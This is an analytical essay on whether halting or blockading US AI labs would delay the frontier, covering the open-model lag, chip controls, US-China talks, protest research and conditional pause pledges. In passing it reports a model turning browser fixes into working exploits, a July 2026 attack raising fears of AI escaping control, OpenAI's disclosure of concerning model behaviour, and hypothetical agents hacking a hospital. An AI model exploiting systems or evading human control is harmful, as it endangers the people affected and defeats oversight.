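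*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains the usual method for measuring how far open models trail closed ones, which is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between them. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The lag therefore measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, not how long the follower would need to reach the leaders' current level.

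The time needed to catch up matters more for a halt. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a follower would need about seven months to close that gap, rather than four. This matches the average lag for Chinese models given earlier, so it is a reasonable working figure.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, the post also notes that private tests could overstate it. People who run them on Chinese models may use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly hosted model can score below its best.

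For some dangers, foreign developers' lag behind American labs hardly matters. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Halting American labs can't remove a capability that anyone can already download, and could only delay those that nobody has reached yet.

### What Chinese developers take from American models

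Through distillation, a developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger measures against distillation in a September 2026 essay, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Amodei evidently thinks distillation helps Chinese rivals, but he also has a commercial interest in stopping it. Companies seldom reveal what they trained on, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress depends on it.

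Chinese developers, like Google, may have learned from OpenAI's o1. Less than five months after o1 came out, Epoch AI was analysing how DeepSeek's R1 rivalled it at a thirtieth of the cost. But DeepSeek, like Google, may already have been working on the same idea.

We can at least calculate how much Chinese developers' dependence on American models would matter. Suppose all American labs stop developing new models for two years and Chinese developers start seven months behind. If the American companies keep selling their existing models, Chinese developers can keep distilling them until they catch up, and only then will they have no leader to copy. The speeds in this table are invented.

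| Chinese developers' speed during the halt | When they take the lead | Frontier delay after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster than before | after about 6 months | 1 month |
| Unchanged | after 7 months | 7 months |
| Unchanged until they catch up, then half | after 7 months | 15.5 months |
| Half throughout | after 14 months | 19 months |

If Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones, the halt could delay the frontier by more than twice the simple limit. But in every row, Chinese developers take the lead before the two years end.

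If Chinese labs copy American advances, that also counts against the argument for racing, because each advance in the United States speeds up China a few months later. Some of China's progress would then not happen without American labs.

### Control of the chips

There is better evidence that Chinese developers need American chips. For years the United States has barred them from buying the most advanced ones, so they have rented computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Chinese companies would hardly have rented computing power abroad if they could have bought equally good chips at home.

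A new American rule to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H200, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit equals about 760 of them. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If the government enforces the rule, no Chinese company could rent enough American computing power for a training run of that size unless the exporter had a licence.

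It is too early to know whether the rule works. Exporters have to find out who their customers' customers are, and some buyers will try to hide it. But all the lags above come from a period when Chinese developers could still rent American chips, so future lags may be longer.

China is trying to do without these chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because they were building their own. He also said they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States has a lot of control over how fast China could continue after an American halt. But he was guessing on television, and his department helped write the new rule. The low number of orders could also mean that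 China is accepting slower progress now so that later restrictions will hurt it less.

A halt could weaken export controls. If American labs stopped training large models, they would order fewer chips, and chipmakers would press the government to let them sell more abroad. A law that halted the labs but relaxed the controls might speed up Chinese developers, as in the first row of the table.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

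Amodei argued in his essay that the leading labs had to slow down. When asked about the essay days later, on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only make it harder to govern AI well, and called for open and inclusive development.

Four days later Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, accused the American companies of wanting to protect their market dominance. It pointed out that they were still buying computing power and releasing models, and that Amodei's essay had appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that safety tests and audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves", because large companies can absorb the cost.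 David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a similar charge, calling the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it.

Part of this charge is now less convincing, because OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August and Anthropic has since put off its next training run. In any case, a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

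Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed bringing China under similar limits on the pace of development, but he also supported chip controls and insisted that "democratic nations" must keep their lead. By accepting these terms, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Americans who want China to slow down as well may have to give up some of their lead.

President Xi Jinping has been more encouraging, at least in general terms. When he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His statement makes it harder to claim that Beijing would dismiss the danger, though it doesn't commit China to stopping if the United States does.

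Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, critics of disruptive protest can't simply assume that China would build the most dangerous systems after American labs stopped. But Chinese developers could take the lead during a long American halt just by carrying on with their work. Once they had caught up, the Chinese government would have to choose whether to pursue superintelligence, and nothing it has said so far shows what it would do.

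### What the September dialogue has produced

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

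The channel could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack if, for example, an American company's AI agents unintentionally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. But the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would also need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

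The Shenzhen meeting produced little that limits AI development. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also covers only military use of AI, not the capabilities of the systems companies build. That same week, Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting and that China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures.

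Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had predicted as much, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said agreement is difficult because the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. Neither has much reason to agree to a freeze. The talks may still help later, because each government will want to know what is happening in the other's labs before it restrains its own. For now, though, anyone considering an American halt would have to assume that China had promised nothing.

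### A national law is unilateral too

Defenders of obstruction answer the replaceability objection by saying that they want laws that bind every lab. Some politicians want such laws too, including the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who in late November called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Such a law would stop OpenAI's American rivals from taking over its work, but it would not bind Chinese developers, who could carry on as those rivals could when protesters chained OpenAI's door.

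The same limit on the frontier delay therefore applies, but with a lead of seven months instead of seven weeks. These figures assume that rivals continue at their previous pace.

| Length of the halt | Frontier delay if one leading lab stops | Frontier delay if all American labs stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | up to 1 month | up to 1 month |
| 6 months | up to 7 weeks | up to 6 months |
| 2 years | up to 7 weeks | up to 7 months |

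A national law is worth about four times as much as a halt at one lab if both last long enough, and about the same if both last a month. For a two-year national halt, the replacement rate would be at least 0.71. Appealing to regulation therefore weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. For a permanent ban in one country, the objection is nearly as strong as it was for a single company.

If such a law stopped only the training of new models, American businesses could also turn to Chinese ones, which some already use because they are cheap. Global Times cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the company's platform, more than American ones. Customers moving from a halted lab to its rivals would not by itself speed up the rivals' research. But American companies could keep training the models they downloaded, so the law would have to define which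 changes to an existing model count as development.

The displacement objection also applies to foreign developers, in two versions that people often confuse. One is that Chinese developers would be less careful, making a catastrophe more likely. DeepSeek's failing grade in the AI Safety Index gives this some support, though there are doubts about what those grades measure. The other is that China would use powerful AI to dominate its rivals, even if it kept the technology fully under control. Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" fits this second fear better. That fear carries little weight with Stop AI, which expects AGI to kill everyone no matter who builds it. A critic who cites China against such protesters has to argue either that American labs are safer or that the protesters are wrong about extinction.

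A legal halt and a blockade both start out unilateral, but a government has ways to slow the rivals its halt doesn't bind, which protesters lack. The rule on rented chips applies to a data centre in Malaysia, where people blocking a door in San Francisco have no influence. A government can also offer or threaten to lift its halt, depending on what China does.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

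Bessent argues that American labs have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended a national programme to build AGI, in the style of the Manhattan Project. On this view, a seven-month lead is small, and a country that gives it up may never regain it.

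But the lead also lets American labs slow down without falling behind. If the United States stopped for three months while Chinese developers continued at their old speed, frontier advances would come three months later and American labs would still be four months ahead. Chan similarly argues that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve diplomatic talks.

A lead can be used up only once. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a leader takes more risks as its lead shrinks, so the three months would have to improve safety enough to offset that added risk. Tighter chip controls could restore part of the lead, unless they led China to make its own chips sooner.

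Rendall and colleagues question whether the lead is worth as much as its defenders think. They argue that a race between the United States and China could end badly in three ways: the United States could be overtaken, fear of being overtaken could start a war, or both countries could lose control of the AI. War is more likely than usual because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Others they cite think spies would soon steal any advantage. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both on its own and with China, which is a much weaker proposal than halting its labs unilaterally.

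How much a Chinese lead matters depends on which of these dangers is largest. If people are likely to keep control of the most powerful systems, which country has them first matters a great deal, and a long American halt could be a serious mistake. If people are likely to lose control, the leading country gains nothing by being first, and even a seven-month delay may be worthwhile. China has the same reason to want that delay, so loss of control is a more promising subject for an agreement than the balance of power.

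## Whether protest at one company changes the rules for all

Defenders of obstruction often answer the replaceability objection by saying that their real aim is a rule for every lab. Such a rule would stop rivals from taking over the obstructed company's work, at least in the countries it covers. By protesting at one company's office, they hope to influence legislators, the company's staff, rival companies and the public.

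This answers the objection, but it replaces a claim about AI labs with a claim about politics, which also needs evidence.

### From a blocked door to a rule

The argument has five steps, and each can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | What would show that it failed |
|---|---|
| People outside the protest hear about the blockade and the reasons for it | The press ignores the blockade, or reports the arrests and leaves out the reasons |
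| They become more willing to restrict AI | Surveys find no change, or more sympathy for the company |
| Legislators, staff or rival companies do something they would not otherwise have done | They act in the same way in places where nobody protested |
| Their action leads to a rule that binds every lab | Only the blockaded company changes, or the labs make promises they can withdraw |
| The rule lowers the risk | Labs evade the rule, or it covers the wrong kind of work |

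Staff and rival companies can change what a lab does without waiting for a law. But these changes are voluntary, so a company can reverse them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

The third step is the hardest to check because it requires knowing what legislators or companies would have done without the protest. Researchers have studied this in other industries by comparing many organisations that faced protests with others that did not.

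### Universities that dropped a clothing supplier

In 2009 the student group United Students Against Sweatshops campaigned against the clothing maker Russell Athletic, which had closed a factory in Honduras after efforts to unionise its 1,300 workers. The students pressured universities, Russell's biggest institutional customers. Within a year more than 75 major universities had pledged to cut ties, including many the campaign had never targeted, and Russell gave in.

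Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2015), in *Social Activism and Practice Diffusion*, studied how the decision to drop Russell spread among universities. Some dropped the company after sit-ins or other disruption on their own campus, some after activists presented evidence, and some without any activism. Decisions based on evidence or made without activism had more influence on universities outside the campaign than decisions that followed disruption. Briscoe and colleagues' explanation is that a university that gives in to a sit-in shows administrators elsewhere that it was under pressure, but not that dropping Russell was a good idea.

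Interviews with administrators support this explanation. Those at universities outside the campaign said their colleagues should not give in to intimidation. They responded much better when the students brought workers from the closed factory to campuses to describe how they had been treated.

The 2015 paper's main finding is that decisions that followed disruption spread less than the others did, which is compatible with disruption having a small positive effect. *For activists, disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2016) makes the stronger claim that disruption hurt the effort to spread the students' victories. But the students tried disruption first and the workers' tour afterwards, so the later decisions may have spread faster partly because the campaign was already succeeding. Briscoe and colleagues also think that early disruptive victories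 can "prime the pump" by drawing attention to an issue before the persuasion begins.

Rival AI labs have even less reason to copy a company that gives in. A university that stops buying one brand of sweatshirt can buy another without falling behind other universities, but a lab that copies a rival's pause gives up revenue and possibly its place in the race. No frontier lab appears to have stopped work because of a blockade, so rivals have had no such pause to copy.

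### Protests against Walmart and their effect on Target

*Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations* (Yue, Rao and Ingram, 2013) examined whether a protest against the American retailer Walmart made its closest rival, Target, more or less likely to propose a store in the same area. Between 1998 and 2008, Walmart proposed 2,049 new stores and met protests against 805 of them. Target proposed 1,110 and met protests against only 74.

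They used 62,576 observations, each covering one town or other settlement in one year. For each, they counted the protests against Walmart within 15 miles over the previous three years. They also adjusted for Walmart's choices about where to build and when to withdraw. The results depended on who protested and what they demanded.

| Protest against Walmart | Target's likelihood of proposing a store nearby |
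|---|---|
| Local residents, merchants or politicians led it | Lower |
| A union backed it | No clear change |
| Its complaints concerned only Walmart | Higher |
| Its complaints concerned big stores in general | Lower when tested alone, no clear change when tested with the other kinds |
| It sought a legal limit on store size | Lower |

The effects were largest where Target had no recent experience of the area. There, one more protest about Walmart alone raised the estimated probability of a proposal by about 1.6 percentage points, and one more protest without union backing lowered it by about 2 points. Where Target knew the area, the changes were 0.3 and 0.7 points. These effects are large relative to the base rate, since Target proposed a store in only about 1% of cases in places near a recent protest. But they are slopes from a statistical model and can't be taken literally at such low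 probabilities, where a 2-point drop would give a probability below zero.

The rise after protests about Walmart alone looks like what the replaceability objection predicts, which is that a competitor moves in where the first company has met resistance. Target's spokeswoman said that it filled "a different niche". An AI lab that considers itself more careful than OpenAI could dismiss a protest at OpenAI on the same grounds.

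But this is also one of the less secure findings. Yue and colleagues repeated the analysis with six other distances and time periods, and the extra rise in unfamiliar areas reappeared in only one of them. They also tested the reverse case and found that protests against Target made Walmart less likely to propose a store, even if the complaints were only about Target. That result rests on only 74 protests, but it suggests that a rival does not always see an opportunity in a protest.

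The finding about store size helps the protesters' case most. A limit on floor area applies to both Walmart and Target, so Target could not escape it through a better reputation. Yue and colleagues conclude that a rival pays more attention to an actual legal proposal than to general complaints. This supports the idea that industry-wide rules overcome the problem of replacement. The study does not support blocking doors, because it counted petitions, lawsuits, requests for hearings and rallies together and did not measure obstruction separately.

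A retailer can also retreat more easily than an AI lab. *Trouble in Store* (Ingram, Yue and Rao, 2010) found that Walmart used store proposals as inexpensive tests and withdrew where protests suggested more trouble ahead. It was more likely to open a store despite protests if it expected the store to be especially profitable. A lab cannot abandon frontier research in one town and carry on in the next, and it expects very large profits from success, so protest alone is unlikely to make it withdraw.

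### The European campaign against GM crops

Neither study shows a protest leading to a national law. The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is a closer comparison, because it opposed a whole technology and ended with restrictions on every company that sold it.

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of genetic modification. According to *Go Mobilize* (Harrison, 2023), a history written to draw lessons for AI protest, opposition rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In 1997 several governments banned GM products that the European Union had approved. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, campaigners got all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM products, which began an unofficial moratorium across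 the EU.

Murphy and Levidow, in *Introduction*, give the same order of events: public protest, then the retailers' withdrawal, then a moratorium by politicians who wanted to regain control. *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation*, an Open University working paper, also describes protest turning into disputes over safety standards while retailers boycotted GM grain. The effects lasted, and by 2018 farmers in Europe were growing GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

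The order of events does not prove that the campaign caused the moratorium, and there are at least two other explanations. One is that Europeans had lost confidence in food regulators for unrelated reasons. GM crops arrived in March 1996, in the middle of Europe's crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls BSE the chief reason science had "taken a beating" in Europe, although the disease had no direct link to genetic engineering.

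The other explanation is a longer-term change in European politics. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, points out that American rules on health and environmental risks were generally stricter than European ones until the mid-1980s. After that, European rules were often stricter on many subjects besides GM food. If European governments were becoming more cautious about risk in general, they might have restricted GM crops even if the campaign had been much smaller or had never happened.

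These explanations don't rule out the campaign as a cause. BSE explains why people distrusted assurances about food, but it was a cattle disease, and someone, probably campaigners, had to persuade them that the lesson applied to modified maize. The result may have depended on both the crisis and the campaign, in which case it makes little sense to ask how much of it each produced.

In the United States, a campaign against GM food won concessions from a few well-known companies but did not change the rules. The consumer group Public Citizen questioned the food's safety, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, opposed it. McDonald's, Frito-Lay, Gerber and McCain Foods announced that they would not buy GM ingredients. But the government kept approving new GM crops and required no special labels, and farmers took up the technology faster than almost any other in the history of agriculture.

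Harrison attributes the difference in Europe partly to allies in government. Green parties were in power in several countries, and each country could set its own rules. These differing rules were inconvenient for biotechnology companies, so the companies came to support common European rules. One small group did obstruct Monsanto, a leading GM company, by taking over its headquarters dressed as superheroes, and the press covered it widely. But the pressure that changed policy came mainly through supermarkets and ministers, and it would have worked just as well without any disruption to Monsanto's laboratories.

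Supermarkets could also drop GM ingredients easily because shoppers gained almost nothing from them. Many people find AI useful and would notice losing it, although a rule against training more powerful models would let them keep the existing ones.

### AI protesters turn to government

AI protesters have been shifting their focus from companies towards government. Stop AI, which began with blockades, announced this change in the summer of 2026 outside San Francisco's City Hall. Gazetteer SF counted about 20 protesters there and reported that the group had struggled to win support in the city, though many residents worried about AI and data centres. Kaufmyn said the change had begun before the court ordered her to stay away from the company. She hoped to persuade every member of the city's Board of Supervisors.

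On 17 September several dozen people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that they asked the mayor and supervisors to declare a local state of emergency over AI. They also called for a pause in developing more powerful systems and a global treaty to limit the capabilities of advanced AI, and they called on the two companies' employees to quit. A city government cannot make treaties and has no authority over data centres in other states, so a declaration in San Francisco would have been mainly a way to get the attention of higher authorities.

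The next large protest was aimed at Congress. On 20 October, activists rallied in 50 American cities and on college campuses (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded that summer to push for federal legislation. It drew on a much wider range of groups than Stop AI does. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, carrying signs about water use and the power of big technology companies as well as the pace of development.

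The breadth of a protest coalition may matter more than its intensity. Yue and colleagues argue that companies discount protests by committed activists, who would protest in any case, and pay more attention when people without a record of activism join in. Legislators may do the same. But a broad coalition may settle for rules on water and jobs that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

AI companies' own staff are harder to dismiss as habitual protesters. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for an international effort to build the tools for slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

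Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. This support from company leaders counts against reading the letter as an employee revolt prompted by protest. Protests may have made some signatories think harder about the danger, but Stan's report does not mention protest as a reason.

### Protest and the incidents of 2026

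So far, no law appears to have resulted from these protests, and no official appears to have credited them with a decision. The protesters' argument therefore has no confirmed example in AI, but this is weak evidence against it, since politicians seldom admit to acting under pressure and laws take years to pass.

Stop AI blocked OpenAI's doors in October 2024 and again in February 2025, and nothing resembling a general rule followed. The staff letter, the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents and Yassamin Ansari's call for a pause all came within five months of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. This timing also makes the incidents a simpler explanation for these developments than blockades more than a year earlier.

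The September march shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a protest from the effect of events around it. The march took place just as OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. If the city had acted the following week, either the march or the disclosure could have been the reason. The effect of the campaign against GM food is hard to isolate too, because activists increased their efforts during the BSE crisis.

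Earlier protests may still have led people to take the July attack more seriously, by exposing them to the argument that AI systems might escape human control. To test this, researchers could compare places that had protests before July with similar places that did not, and check whether opinion or legislators' behaviour changed more in the first group after the attack. They would also need to separate blockades from lawful rallies. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell whether earlier protests contributed to a rise in concern after an incident.

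### How much more likely must a rule become?

Even without good evidence, it is possible to work out how large the indirect effect would have to be. In the three-lab example, the total risk of catastrophe was 0.18, and a one-day blockade of the most careful lab added about 0.00015 to it. Suppose that a longer blockade adds 0.0003, and that a rule for all the labs would cut the total risk by a quarter, or 0.045. The blockade then breaks even if

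increase in the probability of the rule × 0.045 = 0.0003,

which gives an increase of 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the rule had a 10% chance before the blockade, it would need a chance of about 10.7% afterwards. The answer depends on both of the assumed numbers:

| Risk that the obstruction adds | Increase needed if the rule cuts risk by a quarter | Increase needed if the rule cuts risk by a twentieth |
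|---|---|---|
| None | Any increase | Any increase |
| 0.0003 | 0.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.003 | 7 points | 33 points |
| 0.03 | 67 points | No increase is enough |

In the last row, protesters hold back the most careful lab long enough to reduce its chance of being first by 0.2. No plausible political effect could make up for that. Indirect effects can therefore justify obstruction much more easily when it barely holds the lab back. The value of Stop AI's blockade of a closed office, for example, depended almost entirely on whether it made a rule more or less likely.

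Even an increase of 0.7 points can be hard to achieve when it depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a blockade gets serious coverage, a 50% chance that the coverage makes people more willing to restrict AI, a 10% chance that this moves enough legislators to matter, and a 20% chance that their support decides whether a rule passes. The blockade then raises the probability of the rule by 0.5 points, less than the 0.7 required.

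This calculation also assumes that the blockade cannot backfire. If it makes the rule less likely, its indirect effect adds to the risk instead of offsetting it. Suppose that a blockade will either raise or lower the chance of a rule by 2 percentage points. The protesters break even only if the good outcome is at least twice as likely as the bad one. Administrators objected to intimidation in the Russell campaign, which shows that the bad outcome is a real possibility.

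Estimates of what protest has achieved elsewhere are mostly informed guesses. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* puts the effect of protest on the removal of nuclear weapons from Kazakhstan in the early 1990s at 5 to 15 percentage points. That is far above 0.7 points, but it covers everything the protesters did, not a single action. If a whole campaign raised the chance of an AI rule by 10 points, it would reduce the expected risk by 0.0045. Fifteen blockades that each added 0.0003 to the risk would cancel that reduction.

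### If the aim is regulation, why obstruct a company?

A blockade has to do better than the alternatives, as well as better than doing nothing. The same people could hold a lawful rally in the same place, which would add no direct risk. If a rally would raise the chance of a rule by 1 percentage point, a blockade that adds 0.0003 to the risk would have to raise it by about 1.7 points to be as good. The protesters' case therefore depends on how much more blocking the door achieves than a rally would, and most of the evidence about protest in general isn't relevant to that.

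One defence of obstruction is that it is the only way to make a company listen. King (2011) explains that a few senior managers make most corporate decisions and that outsiders have fewer ordinary ways to reach them than to reach a government. This is a good reason to disrupt a company if the aim is to change that company, but a poor one if the aim is to change the law, because legislators hold hearings, answer letters and stand for election.

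Protesters may target one company simply because it draws more attention. The Society Pages, a sociology website, summarises research by Tim Bartley and Curtis Child on the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s. Nearly all the big clothing brands used similar factories, but activists concentrated on large, famous ones such as Nike, partly for their symbolic value. OpenAI, as the maker of ChatGPT, is an obvious choice for the same reason. This explains why protesters gather at OpenAI, but they can do so without chaining its doors shut. Harrison notes that a small protest outside Sam Altman's talk at University College London in May 2023 received wide coverage.

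Breaking the law might also make a blockade more persuasive than a rally, for two reasons. Protesters who accept arrest show that they are sincere, since few people would go to jail for a belief they did not hold. But few of their critics doubt their sincerity, and it doesn't show that they are right. A prosecution also leads to a trial, where an expert such as Stuart Russell can explain the danger under oath and in front of reporters. Kaufmyn's jury, however, heard Russell and still convicted her.

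A stronger defence is that companies help to decide what the rules will be. Biotechnology companies accepted common European rules once the alternative had become worse for them, and AI companies might do the same if protests made the present situation bad enough. But Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers of the September march, said that industry leaders had already asked the American government for regulation and that it had turned them down. If he is right, the government is the obstacle, and obstructing OpenAI puts pressure on a company that has already agreed to regulation.

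But a company that asks for regulation in public can still resist particular rules in private. Harrison reports that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all tried to weaken the EU's AI Act, and that the final law included several amendments OpenAI had proposed. Pressure on a company could help by making such lobbying more embarrassing, but on this argument slowing its researchers contributes nothing. The students who occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington in August 2026 chose a target that fits this reasoning, whereas a blockade of the headquarters mostly inconveniences people who have no say over the law, including some who signed the July letter.

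## Demands that depend on what other labs do

If a lab gives in to protesters and stops alone, its rivals can carry on and make up the lost work. Stop the AI Race, a group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, accounts for this by demanding a conditional pause. It wants the chief executive of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). In a unilateral pause, by contrast, a lab stops some or all of its capability work whatever its rivals do at first.

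### From hunger strikes to a single demand

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Financial Express (2026) reports that Trazzi demanded a freeze on AI development.

Four months later Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said something close to what the group now wants. A Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and every country would pause. "I think so," he replied, according to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*, though he added that the coordination would be hard. He did not commit his company to pausing, and the question assumed that every country had agreed as well. In July 2026 Sébastien Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, replied with a mocking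 meme to a post supporting a coordinated slowdown. Shapira complained that this left people guessing whether Hassabis spoke for the company, a doubt that a formal commitment would remove.

In March 2026 nearly 200 people, by Trazzi's count, marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI's to ask for such a commitment. On 11 July a larger crowd, about 400 according to Financial Express, walked from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes photographs of the route. Sloan joined because the protest had an objective that the companies could conceivably meet. Many marchers had other concerns, including rents, jobs and the environment, and some wanted the companies to restrict all training of new models. Trazzi kept to the argument behind the demand, telling the crowd that the labs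 "can't stop the race, unless other people stop".

Anthropic has come closest to agreeing. Sloan quotes a statement from the company's Anthropic Institute that if there were systems for checking a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The statement is weaker than the demand because it gives an expectation instead of a promise and depends on systems that nobody has built yet, though the Institute says it will help build them.

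### Why a pledge costs less than a pause

A simple game shows why a lab might accept the conditional demand but refuse to stop alone. Two equally matched labs each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters for most of what follows.

As a third choice, a lab could make a binding pledge to pause if its rival pauses or makes the same pledge, and to race otherwise. The table gives one lab's payoff for each combination of choices, assuming for now that each lab can see what the other is doing and that neither can break its word.

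| The lab's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races | Rival pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pledge | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Without the pledge, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing dominates pausing, meaning that a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could each get by pausing together.

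Racing does not dominate the pledge. If the rival refuses to stop, the lab that pledged is free to race and gets 2, the same as if it had not pledged. If the rival also pledges, both pause and each gets 3. Racing does better than pledging only if the rival pauses unconditionally, and the rival has no good reason to do that, because pledging always leaves it at least as well off.

But the pledge doesn't force anyone to stop. Once both labs have pledged, neither wants to withdraw, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If both are racing, though, a lab that pledges alone still gets 2, so it gains nothing by going first. Both situations are equilibria, so labs can stay stuck in the race even though a safe way out is available. Protesters still have some hope, since a lab that loses nothing by pledging first might need only a little pressure to do it.

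The game also assumes that the labs prefer a joint pause to a joint race. A lab that thinks the danger is small might prefer the race, and it would then have no reason to pledge, even if its rivals did.

### What can go wrong with the pledge

Suppose a rival claims to have paused but secretly carries on. If nobody notices, it gets 4 and the honest lab gets 0. If the honest lab notices at once, it starts work again and both get 2. If the chance of detection is q, the rival can expect 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q, from cheating. It would get 3 by pausing honestly, so cheating is the better choice unless q is at least one half. In practice, inspectors would take time to find a hidden training run, and the rival would keep whatever lead it had built by then, so the chance of detection would have to be higher to deter cheating.

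Changing the hardware can make cheating harder. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from more than two dozen researchers for chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Manufacturers would make only these chips during a pause of perhaps ten years. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so governments would have only a few firms to watch. Governments would still have to monitor the training chips already in data centres, and they would have to impose the switch themselves, because a pledge between labs could not.

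Requiring every lab to join creates another difficulty. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies. If each had an independent 90% chance of joining a pause, the chance that all nine would join would be about 39%. The choices would not be independent, since a lab might join because others had, but one lab's outright refusal would still stop the pledge from taking effect.

Leaving out the labs least likely to agree makes a pause easier to start but less useful. A pause by all the American labs would again delay the frontier by only about seven months if Chinese developers carried on as before. The Anthropic Institute's phrase "at or near the frontier" does not make clear whether a developer seven months behind would have to stop.

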